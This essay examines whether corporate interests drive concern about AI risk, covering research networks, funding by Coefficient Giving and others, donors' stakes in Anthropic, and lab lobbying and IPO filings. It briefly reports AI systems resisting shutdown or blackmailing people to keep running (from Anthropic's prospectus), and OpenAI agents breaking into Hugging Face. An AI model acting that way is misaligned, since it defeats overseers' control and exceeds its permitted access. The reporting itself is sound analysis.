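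Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities were more central. The students measured an institution's centrality by how strongly it was linked to other well-linked institutions. A paper with five authors from each of two institutions created a stronger link than one with nine from the first and one from the second. A paper written entirely inside Anthropic created no link, however many people read it. The labs' low ranking therefore shows that they work mostly with their own staff, but it is weak evidence of how much influence they have. Some of a central university's links may be to labs, so it isn't necessarily independent of them.

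The students chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking them against reading lists from LessWrong and several academics. Commenters thought the selection too small. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and suggested that fellowship programmes, which borrow mentors from other institutions, might make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that fellows might also list the university where they were studying. They planned to compare their results with a larger collection.

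### What the labs publish

If the AI companies study distant dangers to distract from present ones, their research topics should reflect that. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and, with help from an OpenAI model, classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The companies contributed to 383 of those and the universities to 795. The category is much wider than AI risk, because it includes biased output and factual mistakes.

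The universities published more, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. The researchers divided each paper's citations among institutions by their share of its authors, so a lab with two of the four authors received half the citations. Other researchers are evidently reading the labs' work, even though the labs mostly write it among themselves.

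The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and Strauss and colleagues found that only academics still researched ethics and bias. Just 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when people use the models, such as medical and financial advice, misinformation, persuasion or copyright. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since companies know most about the harms their products cause and have most to lose by publicising them.

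This only partly fits the distraction theory, because the corresponding figure for universities was 6%, and professors don't have a product to protect. Both groups may have neglected these subjects partly because the companies keep the data needed to study them. Alignment research is also commercially useful, so companies may favor it for that reason rather than to divert regulators. The decline of corporate work on bias is better evidence for the theory than the 4% figure.

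Published papers may also misrepresent what lab researchers think. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. These are unnamed sources from one company. If they are right, OpenAI's published research understates its employees' concern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company uses fear as advertising.

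### How beliefs spread

Who employs safety researchers may matter less than how they entered the field. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four things that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

They begin with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. These persuade her to make a career of reducing AI risk, so she takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time, she reads forum posts about making these models safer. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped her choices is also influencing how companies, universities and governments think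 about AI.

In this account, the researcher becomes concerned about AI risk before she is paid to work on it. Forums expose newcomers to the arguments, career advisers direct them to jobs, and prizes reward work on questions the community already considers important. The LessWrong census supports the part about careers. In 2024, 13% of respondents (34 of 268) had found a job or hired someone through the community at least once, and another 17 thought the community might have helped.

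Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation for the concern that doesn't depend on anyone owning shares, which weakens the corporate-interest claim. But their explanation also makes it harder to treat the views of people outside the labs as independent evidence. The student would have held much the same opinions if she had joined a non-profit instead of a lab, and she might well have moved between the two.

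This closeness also means that safety researchers' ideas get less scrutiny from people who don't share their assumptions, according to Transformer. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

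### Employment and criticism

The claim about outside critics covers both where people work and what they write about the labs. Some people who work at the labs criticize them in writing and others don't, and the same is true of people who work elsewhere.

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, which monitored AI companies' safety practices. McAleese lists it as a one-person watchdog. In 2024 Stein-Perlman argued on LessWrong that the trust Anthropic had set up to help govern the company might have no real power, because shareholders might be able to overrule it. The outside-critics claim describes authors like him. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski also work outside the labs, but their series "Embedded Agency", one of the Forum's four recommended introductions, doesn't discuss any company's behaviour. It covers the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

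Samuel Bowman moved to Anthropic from New York University, where he had led a safety group that McAleese marks as closed. In "The Checklist" (2024), he set out what the company would have to do to bring powerful AI into the world safely. He treated the danger as serious and Anthropic's decision to build the technology as given.

Current employees who publicly criticise their lab are harder to find. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected on X to his employer's legal demands on non-profits that had criticised it, and said he might be risking his career by doing so. More often, people speak out as they leave. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes the letter in which Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safety staff and warned that "the world is in peril". A count of authors by current employer would class anything he published after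 resigning as an outsider's work.

| | Criticises a lab | Does not criticise a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Employed by a lab | Joshua Achiam (OpenAI), post on X about legal demands on critics, 2025 | Samuel Bowman (Anthropic), "The Checklist", 2024 |
| Not employed by a lab | Zach Stein-Perlman (AI Lab Watch), "Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless", 2024 | Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski (MIRI), "Embedded Agency", 2018 |

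The outside-critics claim is true only if people like Stein-Perlman dominate the discussion. The headcounts suggest that the bottom row contains more people than the top one, but they don't show how many of those people are critics. Much of the work in the bottom row resembles "Embedded Agency", the kind of research the Forum's early members wanted to read. Someone could settle the matter by taking a random sample of posts and recording each author's employer and whether the post faults a lab. LessWrong would probably yield more criticism than the Forum, because it accepts arguments about policy and corporate conduct from anyone who registers.

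The table counts only employment, so authors in the bottom row may still have an indirect stake through their donors.

### Who signed the public statements

Statements with many signatures are easier to compare than forum posts, because every signatory has agreed to the same words. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the one-sentence warning of May 2023, as did many of their employees. Outsiders signed it too, including Hinton (who had just left Google), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bengio and many other academics. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign. The statement contained no request for any company to change what it was doing.

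The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, but Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk didn't sign. Other signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. More than 100,000 members of the public later added their names.

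People sign such statements because organisers approach them or because they already agree, so neither list is a representative sample of opinion. Still, the heads of the labs endorsed the warning alongside outside scientists when it committed their companies to nothing specific. When the same scientists asked for a ban on what the labs were trying to build, the lab heads did not sign, and the scientists had to find other supporters.

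## Who pays for work on AI risk

Most people who work on AI safety do so outside the frontier labs, and many of them depend on grants. On the whole, these grants come mainly from the labs, their founders and their investors, as one would expect if the corporate-interest claim were true. This is because the largest donors to the field were also among the first people to buy shares in Anthropic. But these donors were already rich and funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed.

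### The main funders

The biggest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, puts its grants for AI risk at a total of $330 million by 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Some of these grants run for two or three years, so the recipients won't spend all of the money in 2026.

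Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might resist it, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) put Coefficient's total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion. AI risk accounted for about a third of that.

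Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its grants rose from about $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, then fell to about $35 million in 2025. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, donated a volatile cryptocurrency to the institute, which valued the gift at about $665 million when it arrived, though nobody can sell that much of such a coin at its quoted price. Buterin made his fortune from Ethereum and has no known stake in a frontier lab.

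Governments also pay for some of the work. Britain started what is now its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, thinks philanthropy has to fill the gap until governments are ready to regulate. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said that the British and American institutes had found it hard to keep staff.

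The labs have made fairly small grants to outside researchers, such as a $10 million programme that OpenAI announced in December 2023. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is changing that. It plans to give away at least $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Perhaps a quarter of that will go to what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of models.

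| Private funder | AI risk grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stake in a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $350 million | Depends on the donor |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Tallinn invested in DeepMind and Anthropic |
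| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million | Invested in Anthropic under an earlier name |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns part of OpenAI |

The figures for every funder except Coefficient are rough estimates. Of the $476 million in the 2025 column, $416 million, or 87%, came from funders that had bought Anthropic shares or whose main donor had. Including governments, smaller funders and the Future of Life Institute would lower the share, but it would fall below half only if they added more than $350 million from sources without such holdings.

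The table also leaves out what labs spend on their own safety staff. If each of the roughly 373 people Olson counted costs $500,000 a year, which is only a guess, the labs spend about $187 million a year on them, more than Coefficient gave in 2024. Counting that money would make the funding fit better with the claim that corporate interests drive concern about AI risk.

### What the donors own

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz also took part. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the two investors as the AI safety movement's most influential donors.

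Moskovitz reportedly moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit personally from those shares, but if the proceeds go to charity, the causes he supports will still receive more money if Anthropic's value rises. His original fortune is also tied to AI, since it came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is a frontier lab.

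Tallinn has offered a reason for a worried donor to own AI shares. He thinks the world will need his gifts most if AI advances quickly, and AI shares pay off then, which gives him more to donate. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the possibility that the original investment helped AI advance faster. Someone who simply wanted to keep a profitable investment could also use the same argument.

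FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, invested $500 million in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried was then one of effective altruism's largest donors. After FTX collapsed in 2022, its bankruptcy managers sold the stake to help repay customers. Fortune (2025) reported that about two-thirds of the shares sold for $884 million. The rest sold for roughly $450 million later in 2024. None of this profit went to AI safety. Groups that had counted on grants from FTX's charitable fund lost the money, and some had to return what they had already received.

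Coefficient also has family ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient as Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI at the time, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where he led the rewriting of the company's policy for managing catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

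People in the field still argue about the OpenAI grant. According to Campos and Schiff, one side says it helped OpenAI succeed and so brought dangerous AI closer. Others, including Moskovitz, replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety. A grant brings no shares, so it is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy sought a profit. It is better evidence that the people funding work on AI risk and the people building AI belonged to the same small circle.

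### The money from Anthropic's staff

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, that these pledges were worth about $37.8 billion in total. After a later funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, Forbes' *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each* raised its estimates of their wealth, 80% of which is about $93 billion. By comparison, Moskovitz and Tuna had given a little over $4 billion to all causes by November 2025, according to Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*.

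Dario Amodei and some of his colleagues have also signed a public pledge, popular among effective altruists, to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, though it isn't legally binding. According to Transformer, dozens of other employees have almost certainly done the same. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell shares for the first time, up to $6 billion worth, but buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers. Most of the fortune is therefore still in unsold shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, but by early October it had not yet listed.

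Much of the money may go to malaria nets or animal welfare, but even a small part of it would greatly increase funding for AI safety. If the founders gave the field 1% of the pledged $93 billion each year, that would be $930 million, close to what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Most of Anthropic's wealth is still in the founders' accounts, but it has already begun to affect the field's plans. Coefficient says it is expanding its grantees now so that they can make good use of later money, and it invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch.

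Berger told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that nobody could predict what the company's donors would do, since they were just a number of individuals. The Next Web warns that the next wave of money depends on the share prices of the labs that the grantees examine, so the budget for independent scrutiny could shrink when AI companies lose value. That would matter more if investors had fled after a serious accident, when people would need answers, than if AI had stopped improving, which would leave less to scrutinise.

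### The charge that donors bought public distrust

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser at the time, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced Sacks's argument to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps organisations that campaign on AI risk. She lists hundreds of them and says that a few effective altruist donors (Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried) have put more than $1 billion into the cause. She concludes that the movement is "top down".

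Open Philanthropy replied that much of its work supports scientific and technological progress. It said that AI could bring great benefits but also "poses some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. It didn't dispute the sums, which would have been difficult because Coefficient Giving had acknowledged a month earlier, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), that it and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, held "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding. Coefficient Giving had also asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

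Sacks and Weiss-Blatt are right that a few donors pay for most work on AI risk. The evidence that this money made the public distrust AI is much weaker. Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But only 40% of Canadians and 36% of Dutch people agreed, and those donors have not run large campaigns in either country.

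Most of the money for work on AI risk went to things other than public campaigns. For about a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy donors tried to persuade elite institutions, and their grants helped people find jobs in labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Campaigns aimed at the general public came later and were small. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on people who make online videos. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got about 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million.

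A successful campaign about extinction should also have made people worry about it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction last among their concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a similar point to Roytburg, saying that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which aren't what the billionaires talk about. Sacks would have a better case if he said that donors had influenced officials and experts.

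Sacks's charge is often confused with the corporate-interest claim. He accuses a movement of obstructing the AI industry, while the corporate-interest claim is that the industry invented the fear or exploits it. If wealthy opponents of the labs had paid for the alarm, the outside-critics claim would be closer to the truth. Some of Sacks's allies combine the charges and say the "doomers" want rules that would favour Anthropic. That version is at least consistent with who owns the shares, but supporting it would require evidence that donors chose their grants with those shares in mind. Sacks's own firm invests in technology, and he has long argued for leaving AI unregulated, so his motives are open to the same questions.

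### How grants could bias a field without instructions

A donor can change the balance of views in a field without telling anyone what to write. Suppose a funder supports 100 groups of equal quality, half of which criticise a lab in which it owns shares. Each year it renews 80% of its grants to the uncritical groups but only 60% of those to the critics. After five years, about 16 uncritical groups and four critical ones are left, so the critics' share of the field has fallen from half to a fifth. No group has changed its views, and the funder may have had a respectable reason for every rejection.

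The groups that survive may also be careful about what they say. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI safety advocates are not raising the alarm in order to help the labs. But he saw "a real risk" that many were too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt those companies much. If he is right, the bias would affect the field's recommendations more than its claims about how dangerous AI is.

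The prospect of a job at a lab could have the same effect on people whose current salary has no connection to one. A young researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic, for example, may hesitate to call for its closure. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Coefficient pays for training programmes whose graduates go on to work at labs, but it also encourages lab employees to leave and start safety organisations with its money.

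Organisations that work on AI risk differ in their rules on taking money from AI companies and their staff. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from labs. The Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees. Anthropic's revised scaling policy says that its outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has written that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profit that might do the reviewing. Such donations would give the reviewers an indirect stake in the company.

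### Grantees who attack the labs

If indirect stakes silenced people, the groups that receive the most money should be the quietest. Redwood Research received $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025, six months after its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, publicly accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security requirements just before it had to meet them. The following summer, Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers, investigating how the company's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face. The investigation shows some independence from the industry, but it is weaker evidence than his criticism of Anthropic, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival and a donor with Anthropic shares had no reason to object.

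Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient, yet it published an article on whether money from Anthropic's donors would compromise the groups that watch the company. It also printed an attack on Coefficient by Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants AI development halted. She said Coefficient did not fund her "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

Her group's lack of funding fits that accusation and an honest disagreement equally well. A grant-maker who thought that protests would fail, or that a pause would help less careful developers, would also turn her down. Open Philanthropy preferred to work with labs five years before its donor, Moskovitz, bought shares in Anthropic, so those shares can't have caused the preference. Campos and Schiff date it to 2015 and 2016, when Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, all less pessimistic than MIRI, began to shape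 the field. Karnofsky was already close to Amodei, though, and their friendship might have contributed to it.

Tallinn invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, but he also funds people who want to stop them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that owning shares makes donors protect the labs. His grant priorities include speed limits on AI, off-switches and committees that can veto dangerous projects. In 2023 the institute he co-founded organised an open letter asking the industry for a six-month pause. Anthropic did not sign it, and its co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor that the company had a policy of not signing petitions.

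Buterin's gift went to the same institute. So one large investor in AI and one donor without such investments have supported demands for strict limits, while Moskovitz has mostly paid for research and more moderate policy work. In these few cases, holding shares doesn't predict which side a donor takes. Anthropic's employees may give differently, because they have jobs and colleagues there as well as shares. Transformer expects them to give little to PauseAI or MIRI, and equally little to groups that campaign for unrestricted AI development.

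### Whether the worry or the investment came first

If donors bought shares because they were worried about AI risk, their giving should predate their investments. Fortune (2020) described Tallinn as a donor to MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute several months before Anthropic existed. He says he took up the subject in 2009, before DeepMind was founded, after reading Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy had been making grants for AI risk for about five years when Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Moskovitz already had his Facebook fortune, but if that had decided his opinion, he would presumably have dismissed fears about AI, as Mark Zuckerberg did.

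Dates can't show whether a stake later changed what a donor was willing to fund, but changes in spending when the donor gives up the stake offer some evidence. Coefficient's spending on AI risk more than doubled in 2025, the year Moskovitz reportedly gave up his shares, and is set to almost triple in 2026. We wouldn't expect this from someone who had voiced concern about AI risk to support his investment. The evidence is imperfect because AI was also improving quickly and the non-profit that holds the shares still benefits from a higher price.

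Some investors in AI companies do not focus on AI risk. Peter Thiel was MIRI's main donor when Yudkowsky introduced him to DeepMind's founders, and he became the company's first investor. He has since turned against Yudkowsky and his cause, so his stake did not keep him worried about AI risk. Three foundations that bought Anthropic shares at an auction had different priorities. One of their leaders said in ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* that their main request was for workers to have a say when companies adopt AI.

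Grant records could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could compare how often a funder rejects applications that criticise the lab it has shares in with how often it rejects applications of similar quality that criticise a rival. A funder that dislikes confrontation would reject both kinds equally often, whereas one protecting its investment would more often reject criticism of its own lab. Researchers would need the rejected applications for this, and funders rarely publish them.

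Anthropic's listing will create another opportunity to test whether a financial stake affects concern about AI risk. Some employees will sell their shares and leave, while others will keep their shares and stay. If the two groups had similar views beforehand, and those who sold then gave much more to campaigns for strict limits on Anthropic, their stake had probably been discouraging them from giving. If they stopped giving to AI safety altogether, that would suggest their concern had depended on the shares.

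## What AI companies say and lobby for

Most people who worry about AI risk don't work for a frontier lab, but few of them can get a warning onto the evening news or a clause into a draft bill, as the head of a lab can. The claim that corporate interests drive concern about AI risk is therefore most plausible when it is about whose warnings the public hears and whose policy preferences become rules.

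### Which executives warn and which reassure

In late 2024, Garrison Lovely surveyed executives' statements for *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete. He found that the warnings came from a few companies and that most of the industry was reassuring. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote to shareholders in 2024 about benefits that would "astound us all" and didn't mention extinction. When a television interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about extinction, Cook called for regulation and didn't answer the question.

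Some executives are harder to classify. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI, but in an interview four months earlier he had called runaway AI "a real problem" if it ever happened. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told an interviewer that humanity might at some point lose control of AI.

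Lovely also retold a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. He evidently thought that talk of catastrophe was bad for business because it might lead to regulation. This was one person's judgement twelve years ago, though he had a large financial stake in getting it right.

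The same reader suggested that executives choose alarm or reassurance to suit their market. In an example the reader took from a paper on open-source AI, Microsoft-owned GitHub argued against regulating open-source AI, while Microsoft-funded OpenAI argued that developers should not release the most powerful models openly. Microsoft stood to gain from both arguments. The theory also fits Nvidia, which sells more chips when more companies train models, and Anthropic, whose business customers want a careful supplier. But a company founded by people worried about AI risk would also tend to urge caution, so the pattern can't show whether the market produced the message.

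The division that Lovely found partly survived in 2026. In September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a call from President Trump on stage at a conference and agreed with him that there had been too much alarm about AI. Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" that helped China. Earlier, in April, The Philadelphia Inquirer described political committees, backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in the technology industry, that accused AI safety "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders have therefore paid for attacks on people who hold a view that Altman has often expressed.

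### The warnings of September 2026

In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei asked for independent evaluators inside every frontier lab, an industry-wide agreement on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. He claimed that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. Three days before the essay, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules.

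In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, published in the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought they wanted to please investors before their stock-market listings and prepare for a change in the political mood after the midterm elections. He expected the labs that looked safest to win the investment and the deals for computing power, leaving smaller rivals behind a "moat". Investors and chipmakers could create this moat without any new law.

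Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, pointed out that the labs were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose their auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from that agency. Stosz now works for Transluce, an organisation that tests AI systems and has worked with several labs. He has doubts about whether embedded evaluators could investigate thoroughly and stay independent. Organisations like his stand to gain from Amodei's proposal, so his doubts deserve more weight than a rival's would.

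Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, said the executives' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that the companies are spreading fear. On this account, the public's alarm is justified, and the companies endorsed it so they could offer a milder remedy. The companies answered that their record matched their words. Anthropic said it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

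Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, was suspicious of how quickly Altman and Musk had agreed with Amodei. He said he wasn't claiming that anyone had staged the agreement, but that rivals "don't agree that fast unless the deal is good for all of them". That may be true, but the reason could be innocent. A lab that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, but it loses much less if they slow down too. Executives who sincerely feared the technology would therefore welcome a joint slowdown as quickly as those who wanted to protect their profits.

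### Talk of danger and the price of shares

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent regulators a draft prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells them shares. Amodei therefore wrote his essay while his company was preparing to list. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, raised $81.3 billion on 18 November by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The first trade, at $111.50, valued the company at about $2 trillion, including staff options and similar claims on its shares. The price ended the day just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

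SpaceX, which owns xAI, had gone public in June. It raised $75 billion, which rose to $85.7 billion after the banks managing the sale used their option to buy extra shares. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). On 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would probably be ready in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI President Brockman says IPO may be possible in 2027*). If Altman endorsed a slowdown in order to sell shares, it is odd that he postponed the sale on the same day. But OpenAI was also stepping up its private fundraising, so alarm about AI could still have helped it raise money.

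Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had asked how AI companies' lawyers would describe the possible end of civilisation to investors. In a draft of its IPO filing that reporters saw in September, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The public version has 93 pages on risks out of 335, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that its models might resist being shut down or try to blackmail people to keep running, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

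Those 93 pages are weak evidence that Anthropic uses fear to sell shares. American law requires a company to tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if it omits one. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list many risks. Still, Anthropic listed more than most. SpaceX devoted about 38 of its 277 pages to risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That is 14%, half of Anthropic's 28%, though SpaceX is mainly a rocket and satellite business.

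Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus closely and objected, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company had mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of controlling AI mostly as routine engineering. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound as normal as possible. A prospectus is written for investors, so if Anthropic's managers believed that fear attracted investors, they had a reason to emphasize the danger there. They wrote more cautiously than Amodei had in September, although lawyers tone down most things in a prospectus, including boasts.

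The founders' letter to investors fits the hype theory better. They wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which presents the danger as a sign of how much the product can do. The Associated Press concluded in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) that the combination of enormous risk and potential was in some ways the company's main selling point. This supports Serazio's version of the corporate-interest claim, in which a warning can be both sincere and good for sales.

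Warnings may also put off investors. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, said the immediate question was whether misbehaving models would stop Anthropic from growing, and that small investors had "every reason" to doubt its path. Warnings can create legal trouble too, because a chief executive who has said for years that his product may be catastrophic will find it harder to deny that he knew. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm.

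The share price doesn't yet show which effect is stronger. Investors had discussed a valuation of $2 trillion in early October, but at the offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion on the same basis, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The warnings might have caused that drop, but AI shares in general had also weakened in the meantime, and Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter. A hype theorist could point out that the company was still worth far more than the $965 billion of its last private funding round. But Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, about thirteen times what it had been a year earlier, and that would attract investors even without warnings about extinction.

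Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, economists could test the hype theory directly. They would measure how the price moved in the hours after each public warning by Amodei and subtract the movement of similar technology shares over the same period. They would have to exclude warnings that coincided with a new model or a sales report. If the difference were usually positive, investors would be treating warnings as good news. Economists could also give two groups of investors the same description of a company, add a warning from its founder to one group's copy, and ask both groups what they would pay for a share.

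Kinzinger's example of hype was Altman's predictions that AI would eliminate huge amounts of human work. He said their message to investors was that they must not miss out. The hype argument is more persuasive for predictions of job loss than for predictions of extinction, because an employer might pay for a machine that replaces workers. But concern about AI risk doesn't include unemployment. People who remember Altman's "apocalyptic" remarks may be thinking of the ones about jobs.

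The prospectus is also relevant to the suspicion that the labs want to slow down because they can't afford the race. By November Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year. Many of its cloud contracts can't be cancelled, so it would still have to pay for them in a slowdown. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could leave it short of cash. A pause in training would let Anthropic use more of its computers to serve customers, but a long pause would probably hurt the company.

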